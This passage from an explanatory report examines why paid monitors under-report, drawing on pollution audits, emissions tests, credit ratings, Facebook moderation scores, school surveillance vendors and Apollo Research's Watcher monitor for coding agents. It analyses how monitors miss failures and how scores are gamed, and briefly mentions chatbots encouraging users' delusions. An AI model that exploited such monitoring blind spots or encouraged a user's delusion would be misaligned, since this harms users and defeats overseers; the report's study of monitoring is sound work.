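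Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some of the plants under the old system, where auditors did not know that anyone might check them. The auditors had reported particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, above the legal limit in only 7% of readings, while the colleges found them above it in 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

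False reports of compliance were about 80% less common in the treatment group, but they did not disappear. There, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at treatment plants, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In Gujarat, at least, different incentives got much more accurate reports from the same firms, although Max Bazerman and other researchers had argued that auditors deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

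The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

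The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains that pattern. When it acted against plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to severe penalties. More honest reports from an AI monitor would similarly do little if no one who received them was willing to act.

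The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks together because they had too few plants to test each separately, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They added a bonus for accuracy a year later, and the pollution levels that treatment auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as it began. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else that changed then could explain the jump.

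Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could pocket the money or hand some of it back to the plant. Even with back-checks, a plant could still seek out a lenient auditor if auditors were not randomly assigned. A randomly assigned auditor without an adequate fee could not afford to take the measurements. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, so a client or regulator that copied only the cheapest part would have no grounds to expect the full 80%.

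The package seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300 from cleaner air and water, though they warn that the estimates rest on strong assumptions. They also followed the market for only two years, and back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

Honesty is harder to check in AI monitoring than in pollution auditing. Two competent people with the same equipment should get similar readings from one chimney, but they may disagree about whether a chat contains a real threat. The prices in Gujarat suggest a simpler check. Clients and others who rely on a vendor's reports can ask whether the fee would cover the hours needed to read what the vendor is supposed to have read.

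### Emissions tests and factory inspections

A vendor has more to fear from an unhappy client when a rival is ready to take over. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied this pressure using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not attract drivers by charging less, but they could do so by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and might also go to a competitor for repairs, which could be worth far more than the test.

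Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by almost 0.09 percentage points, after adjustment for the cars' make, model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each extra competitor, a garage passed roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed.

Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates without observing any cheating, and areas with many garages could differ from areas with few in ways the data do not record. But other patterns make an innocent explanation less likely. Nearby competitors did not raise pass rates at facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Competition also had almost no effect on cars from 2001 or later, whose tests are harder to manipulate. Garages in their first year of testing, which still had to find customers, responded to competition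 about four times as strongly as established ones.

The inspectors gained little from leniency. Almost all earned an hourly wage, and undercover operations had rarely found them taking bribes, so the garages probably chose to be lenient. A monitoring vendor could likewise produce lenient reports even if its reviewers had no personal reason to. New York conducted nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, at least one for every facility. But it revoked only 66 licenses and suspended 109, so a garage had about a 2% chance of serious punishment that year.

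Factory audits allow a more direct comparison between payers. Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from distant factories often hire auditors to look for child labor, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits that one large company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. When the factory or its agent paid instead of the brand, auditors recorded an average of 5.9 violations instead of 6.5, about 8% fewer. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations.

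The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting characteristics such as its size or industry cannot explain these gaps. The auditing company also assigned staff mainly by language and availability. But conditions in a factory can change between audits, and no one did back-checks, so the data don't show which count was more accurate.

An 8% difference is far smaller than the 80% drop in Gujarat, but the two figures measure different things, since one counts violations and the other counts false reports of compliance. The Gujarat researchers also changed much more than the source of the fee. In addition, the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid may have had little power to replace the auditor. If this helps explain the smaller difference, the right to choose and dismiss the monitor matters more than who pays.

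*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) argues from its results that audited organizations should not pay their auditors and that clients should rotate the auditors they use. After each rotation, the new monitor has to learn the work again. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this takes long, as when a financial auditor learns a company's books, appointments of more than a year may be better. The same probably applies to a vendor that has to master an AI company's rules. Moving individual reviewers between clients would be easier than changing vendors, and it is closer to what the factory data support, since those data concern returning people rather than returning firms.

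Monitors tend to be more lenient when they can sell other services to the company they monitor, according to Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a summary of a research review by Short and Toffel. TaskUs and Accenture also do customer support for OpenAI, so a dispute over moderation could put that revenue at risk. That doesn't show that either company has softened a report.

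### Shopping for a lenient monitor

A client that can choose its monitor can look for a lenient one instead of pressuring a strict one. Economists have studied this behavior closely in credit ratings, the grades that agencies such as Moody's give to bonds and other investments. The company selling the investment, called the issuer, usually pays for the grade.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model how an issuer buys a credit rating. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency gets evidence about which it is, correct more often than not, and proposes a rating that may be more favorable than the evidence supports. The issuer sees the proposed rating first, and it is published only if the issuer pays. Some investors take published ratings at face value, while others understand the agency's incentives. If an investment with an inflated rating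 fails, the agency may lose future business.

In this model, agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take ratings at face value and when agencies lose less by getting caught. The authors expect both conditions during booms. They also find that two agencies can leave investors worse off than one, even if competition makes neither agency less honest, because the issuer can collect two ratings and publish only the more favorable one.

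Shopping around for the mildest report can mislead people even when every monitor is honest. Suppose an AI product has a serious fault, and each of three monitors, working independently, has an 80% chance of finding it. If the company hires one at random, the chance that the fault goes unreported is 20%. If the company tries all three and keeps the mildest report, that chance rises to about 49%, because all three find the fault only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

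Shopping among vendors works only if they disagree. Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show that agencies give similar ratings to simple investments, so issuers gain little by shopping, but ratings of complex investments can differ enough to make it worthwhile. Judging AI behavior is often more like rating a complex investment. Vendors should mostly agree when identifying a known illegal image, but much less when judging whether a model encouraged a user's delusion.

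A company can also have good reasons to prefer a vendor that reports less. If it tests three vendors on the same chats and picks the one with the fewest flags, it may be trying to hide problems, or it may want fewer false alarms. An outsider cannot tell which without knowing how many of the rejected vendors' flags were correct.

Ratings shopping certainly happened. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, as acknowledging that "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". They also cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that corporate bond ratings became more favorable to issuers and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. The evidence on how much damage such incentives did is mixed. Another study Bolton and colleagues cite, of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, linked ratings to several signs of bad incentives but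 found no general decline in standards.

Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they see the rating, and that the law require publication of every rating an agency produces. In their model, these rules make agencies truthful and leave issuers nothing to gain from shopping for a better rating. But an agency certain of its fee has less reason to work hard, which the Gujarat researchers addressed with back-checks. A similar rule for AI monitoring would require the client to pay each vendor for its trial regardless of what it found, and to disclose all the trial results to anyone asked to rely on the chosen vendor's reports.

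### Does reputation keep monitors honest?

A vendor can reply that no one would hire a monitor known for hiding things. Credit rating agencies made this argument for years. In 2002 Standard & Poor's told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the value of its ratings business was "wholly dependent on continued market confidence". In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley support the argument with a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound, but they still find some distortion because whoever buys a rating need not reveal it.

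Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined the same defense and found that it works only under certain conditions. In their model, an agency may repeatedly build a good reputation by reporting accurately and then use it to sell inflated ratings. They recommend replacing payment by the issuer with what they call a "platform-pays" model. Like the central pool in Gujarat, this would break the direct financial link between the monitor and the company it judges.

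Both models concern a market in which mistakes eventually show, because anyone can look up the rating of a bond that defaulted. Even then, a monitor may lose its reputation only after its mistake has done harm. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

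Reputation gives vendors much less reason to be careful when their reports are confidential. Outsiders cannot search private chats for missed cases as they searched Facebook. Even when someone gets hurt, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the vendor missed the warning signs or flagged them to a client that did nothing. A vendor can therefore escape blame for carelessness, and it gets no public credit for flags its client ignored. A new vendor has even less to lose because it has no record yet.

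Such a vendor still has a reputation among clients, but it may be for leniency rather than accuracy. Duflo and colleagues point out that under the old system in Gujarat, auditors had reason to become known for leniency because plants would then hire them again. They also found some signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but this incentive was too weak to prevent widespread false reporting.

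A monitor's reputation among its clients gives it more reason to report accurately when missed cases harm the client and the client can discover them. A school that learns of a pupil's suicide attempt from a parent, after its monitoring vendor raised no flag, has good reason to complain and to warn other schools. An AI company may likewise complain if its monitor misses users who plan violence, but it may not complain if the monitor fails to report that the company's own model encouraged them.

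In the earlier example, the vendor faced a 5% chance of exposure. If confidentiality cut that to 1%, the expected cost of hiding the problem would fall from $250,000 to $50,000. The vendor would then save money by staying silent whenever reporting the problem would raise its chance of losing the contract by more than 2.5 percentage points.

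## What do accuracy scores and service targets reward?

A client can write *service targets* into the contract and check whether the vendor meets them, so it doesn't have to rely on the vendor's reputation. These targets are numerical goals for speed, volume or quality, and are often tied to payment. The usual measure of quality is a *quality score* like Facebook's "accuracy" figure, the share of sampled decisions that the client's own checkers agree with.

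### How Facebook scored its contractors

At Cognizant's Phoenix site, a moderator made about 1,500 decisions a week. Newton found that Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random, and a second Cognizant employee judged the same posts. Facebook's staff then rechecked some of those second opinions, and the combined results produced the accuracy score. Moderators had to choose the right reason as well as the right action, so someone who correctly deleted a post but cited the wrong rule lost a point.

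A moderator could appeal to the checker, which people at the site called "getting the point back". Cognizant later made this harder by requiring a more senior contractor to approve each appeal first. Moderators who had lost too many points could appeal to Facebook, but Cognizant sometimes fired them before Facebook answered.

Facebook set an accuracy target of 95% for the Phoenix site, which usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. The Tampa site had a target of 98% and regularly missed it, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. Barrett gives 98% as Facebook's general goal for its sites. Two of the Dublin moderators he interviewed said they had lost their jobs after their scores fell to the mid-90s.

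A sample of this size is too small to judge one person's week fairly. With 55 decisions checked, each error lowers the score by nearly two points, and three errors bring it below 95%. If a checker would agree with 97% of all a moderator's decisions, the sample would still contain three or more errors in about 23% of weeks by chance. The sample is even worse at catching a rare, serious mistake. If a moderator wrongly dismisses one credible threat among 1,500 posts, the chance that no checker looks at it is about 96%. Pooling the samples of a thousand moderators removes most of the noise, so the score is a fairer measure of a site than of a person, but rare mistakes still have little effect on it.

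The vendor's income can also depend on these numbers. TaskUs, one of OpenAI's content moderators, says in its annual report for 2025 that many of its contracts set requirements for timing, service levels and quality, and that missing them could reduce its revenue. The contracts typically last one to three years, and some clients can leave at any time by giving notice. Its largest client supplied 26% of its revenue in 2025. These statements cover all the company's services, including customer support, and TaskUs does not disclose how much a missed target costs. Conectys' *Content Moderation Outsourcing* (2025), a buyer's guide from another moderation vendor, suggests asking whether a missed target leads to penalties, service credits (discounts for poor service) or a plan to fix the problem.

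Vendors also bill for time and volume. Accenture sent Facebook monthly invoices that listed the hours its moderators worked and the amount of content they reviewed, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2021. Accenture received $50 or more an hour for each moderator in the United States, while starting pay in some cities was $18 an hour.

A service target can increase the hours moderators must spend reviewing content. After the moderators' settlement, Accenture managers told child-safety reviewers by email that a new contract with Facebook required 6.3 hours a day "actively in production", up from 5.5, according to The Intercept's *Weeks After PTSD Settlement, Facebook Moderators Ordered to Spend More Time Viewing* (2020). Facebook said it had not raised its guidance on production hours for any vendor, and Accenture said Facebook had not instructed it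 to make a change. Neither company explained why the emails attributed the new standard to the contract.

### Agreeing with the client

A Phoenix moderator whom Newton calls Miguel thought the quality score was fake. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," he said. If he and the checker both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, Cognizant got credit for a correct decision.

Even the client's written rules did not settle what counted as correct. After the rapper XXXTentacion was killed in 2018, Cognizant's moderators deleted posts that mocked his death, along with some that only condemned him as a domestic abuser. Facebook then told them to allow the mockery because he was a "violent criminal". But as BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* points out, Facebook's rules made that exception only for people convicted of a violent or sexual crime, and he had died awaiting trial. A moderator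 who applied the rule as written would presumably have lost points.

Facebook also changed its instructions to moderators. When people used a gas station emoji as slang for selling marijuana, moderators at first deleted the posts under the drugs policy. Facebook told them to stop, then later reversed that decision. The same deletion therefore counted as correct, then as an error, then as correct again, though the posts were no more or less harmful.

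In other cases the two reviewers disagreed about the facts. Christopher Gray, a moderator in Dublin, deleted a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest because he thought the baby was dead. The checker thought there was too little evidence of this and marked the deletion as an error. No one in the dispute knew whether the baby was alive, so the score reflected only whose interpretation prevailed.

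A client has good reasons to want a vendor's reviewers to agree with its own checkers. It wrote the rules, it answers to the public for them, and users deserve the same treatment from every reviewer. But agreement is a poor goal when the client's judgment is in question. For example, a vendor's reviewer might flag a chat because the AI model encouraged a user's delusion, while the AI company's checkers consider the reply acceptable. The disagreement counts as an error and lowers the reviewer's score. After a few such errors, the vendor will probably train its staff to stop raising the issue, even if no one threatens its contract.

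### Why a useless monitor can be 99.99% accurate

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a monitor judges correctly. It can mislead badly when harm is rare. If 100 of an AI company's one million sessions are harmful, a monitor that flags nothing is right about the other 999,900, so it is 99.99% accurate.

Two other measures reveal the problem. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and *precision* is the share of flags that are harmful cases. The monitor that flags nothing has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because it has no flags.

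Now suppose a better monitor has 93% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. It catches 93 of the 100 harmful sessions but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 93 of its 10,092 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%. Its overall accuracy is 99.0%, lower than that of the monitor that does nothing.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor. The formula is

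precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

With recall fixed at 93%, the results for one million sessions are:

| Harmful sessions | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 93 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 93 | about 1,000 | 8.5% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 93 | about 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 930 | 9,990 | 8.5% |

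If a vendor installs the same monitor at two companies, its flags could be right nine times as often at one of them only because a larger share of that company's sessions is harmful.

Some clients use a combined measure. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) compares reviewers partly by "informedness", which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags nothing scores zero on this measure. But cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises informedness only from 92% to 92.9%, even though it makes each flag nine times as likely to be right. A buyer therefore needs to see recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate separately.

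### What Apollo Research publishes about Watcher

The 93% and 1% in the example are close to real advertised figures. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* claims that its monitor for coding agents "catches 93% of high-severity failures" and has a false positive rate under 1% on benign tool calls. A tool call is a single action by the agent, such as running a command or editing a file.

Watcher Live checks each action in up to three stages. Fixed rules approve or reject about 55% of actions. A cheap language model screens the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger model. That model rates severity from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic for the organization), and by default Watcher blocks anything rated 6 or higher.

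Apollo measured recall on a test set of 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions. It used an automated process to insert failures of a chosen type and severity into records of real coding sessions. The default version of its monitor caught 92.9% of the cases at severity levels 8 to 10, including every case at levels 9 and 10, and blocked none of the benign calls at levels 1 to 3. A cheaper version caught 88.4%.

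Blocking no benign calls in the test is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If three tenths of the test calls, or about 590, were benign, a monitor that wrongly blocks 0.5% of benign calls would have about a 5% chance of blocking none of them.

Apollo also reports that Watcher blocks fewer than one in 1,000 actions in day-to-day traffic. Its false alarm rate in that traffic must therefore be below 0.1% of actions, at most a tenth of the rate in the first example. Apollo does not publish a base rate for severely harmful actions, so the share of blocks that stop them is unknown. If 100 of every million tool calls were severely harmful and Watcher caught 93 of them, those 93 would make up more than 9% of its blocks. If only ten were severely harmful, severe cases might make up about 1% of blocks. Some of the other blocks would stop less severe actions that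 a client also wanted to prevent.

Readers also can't directly compare a rate per tool call with a rate per session. An agent may make 100 calls in one session. If all were harmless and each had an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, 63% of such sessions would contain at least one false alarm. With a 0.1% chance per call, about 10% would.

The recall figure calls for more caution because Apollo built the test set and adjusted the monitor's models, instructions and thresholds to do well on its own evaluations. Developers have to tune on something, but a tool usually does somewhat worse on cases that weren't used to develop it. AI models also produced most of the labels. One Apollo researcher rated more than 100 attack steps by hand, and Apollo compared the models' ratings with those before using the models to label thousands more.

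Apollo discloses its full severity scale, the models it uses and the thresholds at which they act. A buyer would still need to know how often its own agents do serious damage, how many real failures Watcher catches on the buyer's systems, and how many of Watcher's blocks are mistaken. The buyer can learn about false alarms by running the tool for a month and reviewing the actions it blocked. Recall, the share of real failures that Watcher catches, is much harder to measure because someone has to find the failures it missed.

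### How to raise a score without doing better work

*Metric gaming* means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It needn't involve fraud, and a client can accidentally encourage it by how it sets up the measurement. Moderators have described some of the methods below firsthand, while others are only inferences from how the scores work.

Checking only flagged items is the easiest way to hide missed cases, and it is standard practice. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom based partly on discussions with six platforms, explains that human moderators generally see only content that software has flagged or users have reported. In the example with 100 harmful sessions, human reviewers could judge all 10,092 flags correctly and earn a perfect quality score without seeing the seven missed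 sessions. A vendor that also runs the software could raise its score by flagging only obvious cases. This is an inference, and no published case shows a vendor choosing its sample to raise its score.

There is better evidence that speed targets affect decisions. Gray's team leaders at CPL expected him to spend 30 to 60 seconds on each item, which came to 600 to 800 items a shift, and he sometimes got through 1,000 when the queue backed up. Valera Zaicev, who also worked at CPL, told Barrett that moderators under such pressure typically leave up material that perhaps should come down. In Phoenix, Miguel had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain when his daily count fell into the 200s, and asking a more experienced colleague for help slowed him down. Facebook denies that its contractors enforce quotas and says they encourage reviewers to take as long as they need. The Bureau of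 Investigative Journalism (2025) described how outsourced moderators for companies such as Meta and TikTok still faced "gruelling targets".

A reviewer can also learn to predict the checker's answer instead of judging the case. During breaking news, Phoenix moderators tried to agree among themselves on how to treat an image, and sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. They may simply have wanted to be consistent, but the score gave them a reason to care more about consensus than about the image. Automated monitors could have the same problem, though this too is an inference. A monitor trained on the client's past decisions will probably reproduce the client's mistakes and score well for doing so.

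Moderators described disputing errors to raise their scores. Clifford Jeudy, who worked at the Tampa site, estimated that he got about two thirds of his errors overturned. At that rate, a moderator who first scored 92% would finish at about 97%. Some of those appeals were surely justified, because checkers make mistakes too. But checkers in Phoenix faced pressure and even threats to change their rulings, so a successful appeal didn't necessarily mean the moderator had been right. Jeudy said the scores "were never accurate" because moderators won back so many points.

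A narrower definition of harm can turn missed cases into correct decisions. Suppose the seven missed sessions in the example all contained threats without a named victim. If the client stops counting such threats as harmful, recall rises from 93% to 100% even though the monitor behaves exactly as before. Ofcom warns that narrow policies can let more harm through, but it describes this as a trade-off with free expression and does not accuse anyone of adjusting definitions to improve a score. Vendors sometimes write definitions themselves. At Cognizant, a team leader in Phoenix invented a test for images of choking. A vendor could therefore narrow a definition to raise its score without the client's knowledge, although there is no evidence that Cognizant's rule had anything to do with its score.

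Finally, a vendor can choose an easy test. Watcher's published figures show how much the mix of cases matters. Watcher caught every test case at levels 9 and 10, so all its severe misses were at level 8. If the three levels were equally common in the test, it caught only about 79% of level 8 cases. A test with more 9s and 10s would have produced a higher headline figure, although nothing suggests that Apollo chose its mix to raise the score. Apollo argues that its method makes the test harder than the artificial settings researchers often use, because real coding sessions are more complex and give an attacker more options. That is plausible, but a buyer would have to compare the tests to confirm it.

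### Paying for what can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why strong incentives can backfire even when no one cheats. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some much better than others. Time and energy are limited, so working more on one task makes it harder to work on the rest. When the employer pays more for results on a well-measured task, the worker shifts effort to it from the others. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer does better with a weaker incentive, and sometimes with a flat wage.

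The case for a flat wage depends on people doing some work without extra pay. That seems reasonable to expect of moderators, several of whom told reporters they took the job seriously because they wanted to protect people. It may be less reasonable to expect of a vendor, whose managers decide how many hours to spend on work that earns nothing extra.

A reviewer with a free hour can close 60 routine flags, or she can read a month of one user's chats to work out whether scattered angry remarks add up to a plan. If the client pays by the case, closing the flags earns 60 times as much. Even an honest, hard-working vendor would tell her to close the flags, and raising the price per case would make the problem worse.

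Holmström and Milgrom also found that it can help to give easily measured tasks to some workers, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to others, with weak ones. A client could pay one team by the case to handle clear-cut material such as spam, and another by the hour, with no volume target, to carry out investigations.

Their result is not an argument against all performance pay. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat rewarded accurate reporting, which was what the regulator wanted. Performance pay becomes riskier when the measure matches the goal less closely. A quality score based only on flagged chats and on agreement with the client is quite a poor measure of how well a firm finds harm.

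### Why clients still need targets

Without targets, a client would have to choose vendors by price and sales talk. Conectys warns buyers against vendors that give vague answers about accuracy, because buyers can't compare vendors without accuracy figures and an explanation of how each vendor measured them. Conectys advertises its own high scores, so it has an interest in promoting this view, but the point is sound. For example, it reports 94.69% accuracy for an unnamed social media company, against a target of 91.97%, and productivity at 113.3% of target. Without knowing which decisions the client checked, a reader can't tell whether Conectys's reviewers caught more harm than other vendors' reviewers.

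Better measurement can also show a client what to fix. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* describes a set of expert-labeled examples that the company uses to score both human teams and AI models. In a comparison on adult content, the AI models did about as well as a single non-expert human but not as well as the experts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared one trained outsourced reviewer with a majority vote of three, scoring both against expert judgments. The vote improved F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by 3.4 percentage points in one policy area and 2.7 in another. Some of a single reviewer's errors are therefore random and can be corrected by adding reviewers, and a client that only replaced low scorers would keep getting such errors. The experts still apply the client's policy, so their labels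 can't show whether the policy is wrong.

Errors can also point to problems on the client's side. Six current and former Phoenix employees told Newton they had made mistakes after following an outdated instruction at the top of their internal news feed. A manager who sees many people make the same error on the same day can look for a confusing instruction before blaming the moderators. Barrett doubts that Facebook's scores are reliable but calls internal auditing a good idea.

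Speed targets have a legitimate purpose too. Ofcom notes that suspect posts may stay online until a moderator reviews them. If someone uses a chat to plan an attack for tonight, a reviewer who opens it tomorrow will probably be too late to help prevent it. According to Conectys, many platforms aim to review priority text within an hour. An AI company could set a similar limit for the first review of possible threats, then give investigators as long as they need.

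## When does a paid monitor raise too many alarms, and who acts on them?

How many flags a client wants depends on whether a false alarm or a missed problem would hurt it more. An AI company that pays to have its own product monitored may prefer few, since a flag could later become evidence in court. A school may prefer many, because a false alarm usually leads to an awkward conversation with a student, while a missed threat could end in a death and a lawsuit.

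A client that compares the two costs should want a flag whenever

chance that the case is harmful > F ÷ (F + M),

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed case. Suppose a school puts M at 1,000 and F at 1, counting only its staff's time. It should then want to see anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. But the student also pays for a false alarm, in embarrassment, fear and sometimes arrest. If those costs come to 9, F rises to 10 and the threshold to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a school can choose sensibly for itself and still flag far too much once the students' costs count.

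Schools have reason to set M very high. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) quotes Jeff Patterson, who runs the monitoring firm Gaggle, as saying that if a student makes a threat on a school device, "the school's going to be held liable". A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Vendors also use this fear in their marketing. Lightspeed Systems, for example, has headlines on its website about two young people who died by suicide and whose families blame chatbots, according to Gizmodo's *Monitoring Students’ Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now*.

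### What the school vendors scan

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) covers 14 firms that monitor American students online, found through procurement records and a directory of educational software. Two coders recorded what each firm's website said about its service. All 14 use automated scanning, and 12 scan around the clock, including outside school. Only six reported that their own staff check the software's flags.

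That count is probably one too low. The researchers list Gaggle as having no human reviewers, but Gaggle says its trained staff review every concern before a district hears about it, and reporters who investigated the firm also describe this review. The study also relies on vendors' websites, which are advertisements, so it shows what vendors offer but not how well they do it.

| Vendor | Examples of what it scans | Do people at the vendor check flags? | Who gets the alert |
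|---|---|---|---|
| Gaggle | School email, documents, browsing, AI chats | Yes, according to Gaggle | School officials; sometimes police |
| GoGuardian (Beacon) | Searches, AI chats | Yes | Designated school staff |
| Lightspeed (Alert) | AI chats, other online activity | Yes | Counselors and school administrators |
| Bark | School email, documents, browsing | Yes | Schools and parents |
| Securly | Searches, AI chats, social media | None reported | District officials |

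Bark gives schools its basic service free and charges for add-ons and a fuller service for parents. By 2021 it covered more than five million children, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*. Frightening alerts could help Bark sell the paid service, though there is no evidence that it sets its alerts for that purpose.

School monitoring companies have most recently begun scanning students' conversations with chatbots. GoGuardian started looking for signs of self-harm in chats with ChatGPT, Gemini and Talkie-AI in summer 2025 (GoGuardian, 2025). Gaggle can raise an alert from text a student has typed into a chatbot but not sent. According to Lightspeed Systems' *Governing AI in Schools*, the company's web filter lets staff read the conversations, and its Alert product reports signs of danger to counselors and administrators.

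Securly has published the most useful figures on AI chats. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports that the company examined nearly 1.2 million interactions in more than 1,300 districts between December 2025 and February 2026. It flagged 2% of them, over 24,000, as potentially unsafe, compared with 0.4% of internet searches. Students may confide more in a chatbot than in a search engine, or the chat monitoring may be less accurate. Securly's chief executive, Tammy Wincup, noted that the company had spent years refining its search monitoring, while its work on AI chats was brand new. If chats were no more dangerous than searches, and the 0.4% figure were right, four out of five chat flags would be false alarms. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations, because Securly counted flags but not how many were correct.

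Some of these chats take place on Securly's own chatbot, which accounted for 28% of the interactions. When that chatbot gives a harmful reply, Securly has some of the same conflict of interest as an AI company.

### From the software to the school

*Beyond the Classroom* reports that Gaggle's software compares what students write with a list of blocked words, which covers profanity as well as self-harm, violence, bullying and drugs. The software sends a screenshot of anything suspicious to a reviewer. If the reviewer thinks it may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, and it telephones if danger is imminent. In rare cases where nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

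Students suing the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, allege that Gaggle, the firm the district hired, outsources its reviews to contractors, according to the AI Incident Database. If they are right, the first human review depends on contractors the district did not choose.

Other firms usually leave the next step to the school. O'Daffer and colleagues found only two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, that reported contacting the police themselves. But when GoGuardian sends an alert after hours, districts often ask local police to visit the student, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. The same sentence from a student may prompt both a counselor's question and a police visit.

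### What the Associated Press found

Vendors rarely publish their false-alarm rates, so the Associated Press used a public records request to get data from the Lawrence school district. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that one vendor, Gaggle, alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 alerts about homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". After Gaggle deleted photography students' pictures, staff called the students to the principal's office over suspected nudity. Students who had kept copies could show that their pictures contained no nudity.

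When harms are rare, a precision of about one third is fairly good. But if Gaggle followed its stated process, its reviewers had already read these cases, and most of what they passed on was still harmless. The figure also depends on the judgment of school officials, who could have dismissed a real warning, and it doesn't count missed cases. The officials said they took the concerns seriously, that they had changed the settings to reduce false alerts, and that Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Anne Costello, a school board member, described the arrangement as a trade for "the greater good".

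In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle, which monitored the school account she was using, flagged the message, and the flag led to her arrest the same morning. Her parents' lawsuit says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her parents from speaking to her until the next day. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

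Her mother blamed "stupid technology" that ignored context. Patterson replied that the school system had not used Gaggle as intended, and that he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". A teacher would want to know about a remark that offensive, so flagging it may have been defensible. The adults' response was the greater failure, though Tennessee's law gave the school little room for a milder one.

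The hospital cases in Polk County, Florida, are harder to judge because the figures do not include what happened to the students afterwards. Over four years, the district's safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these may have saved a life, and others may have been unnecessary. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said many children remember such examinations as traumatic. The district did not comment.

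### Why false alarms cost the vendor little

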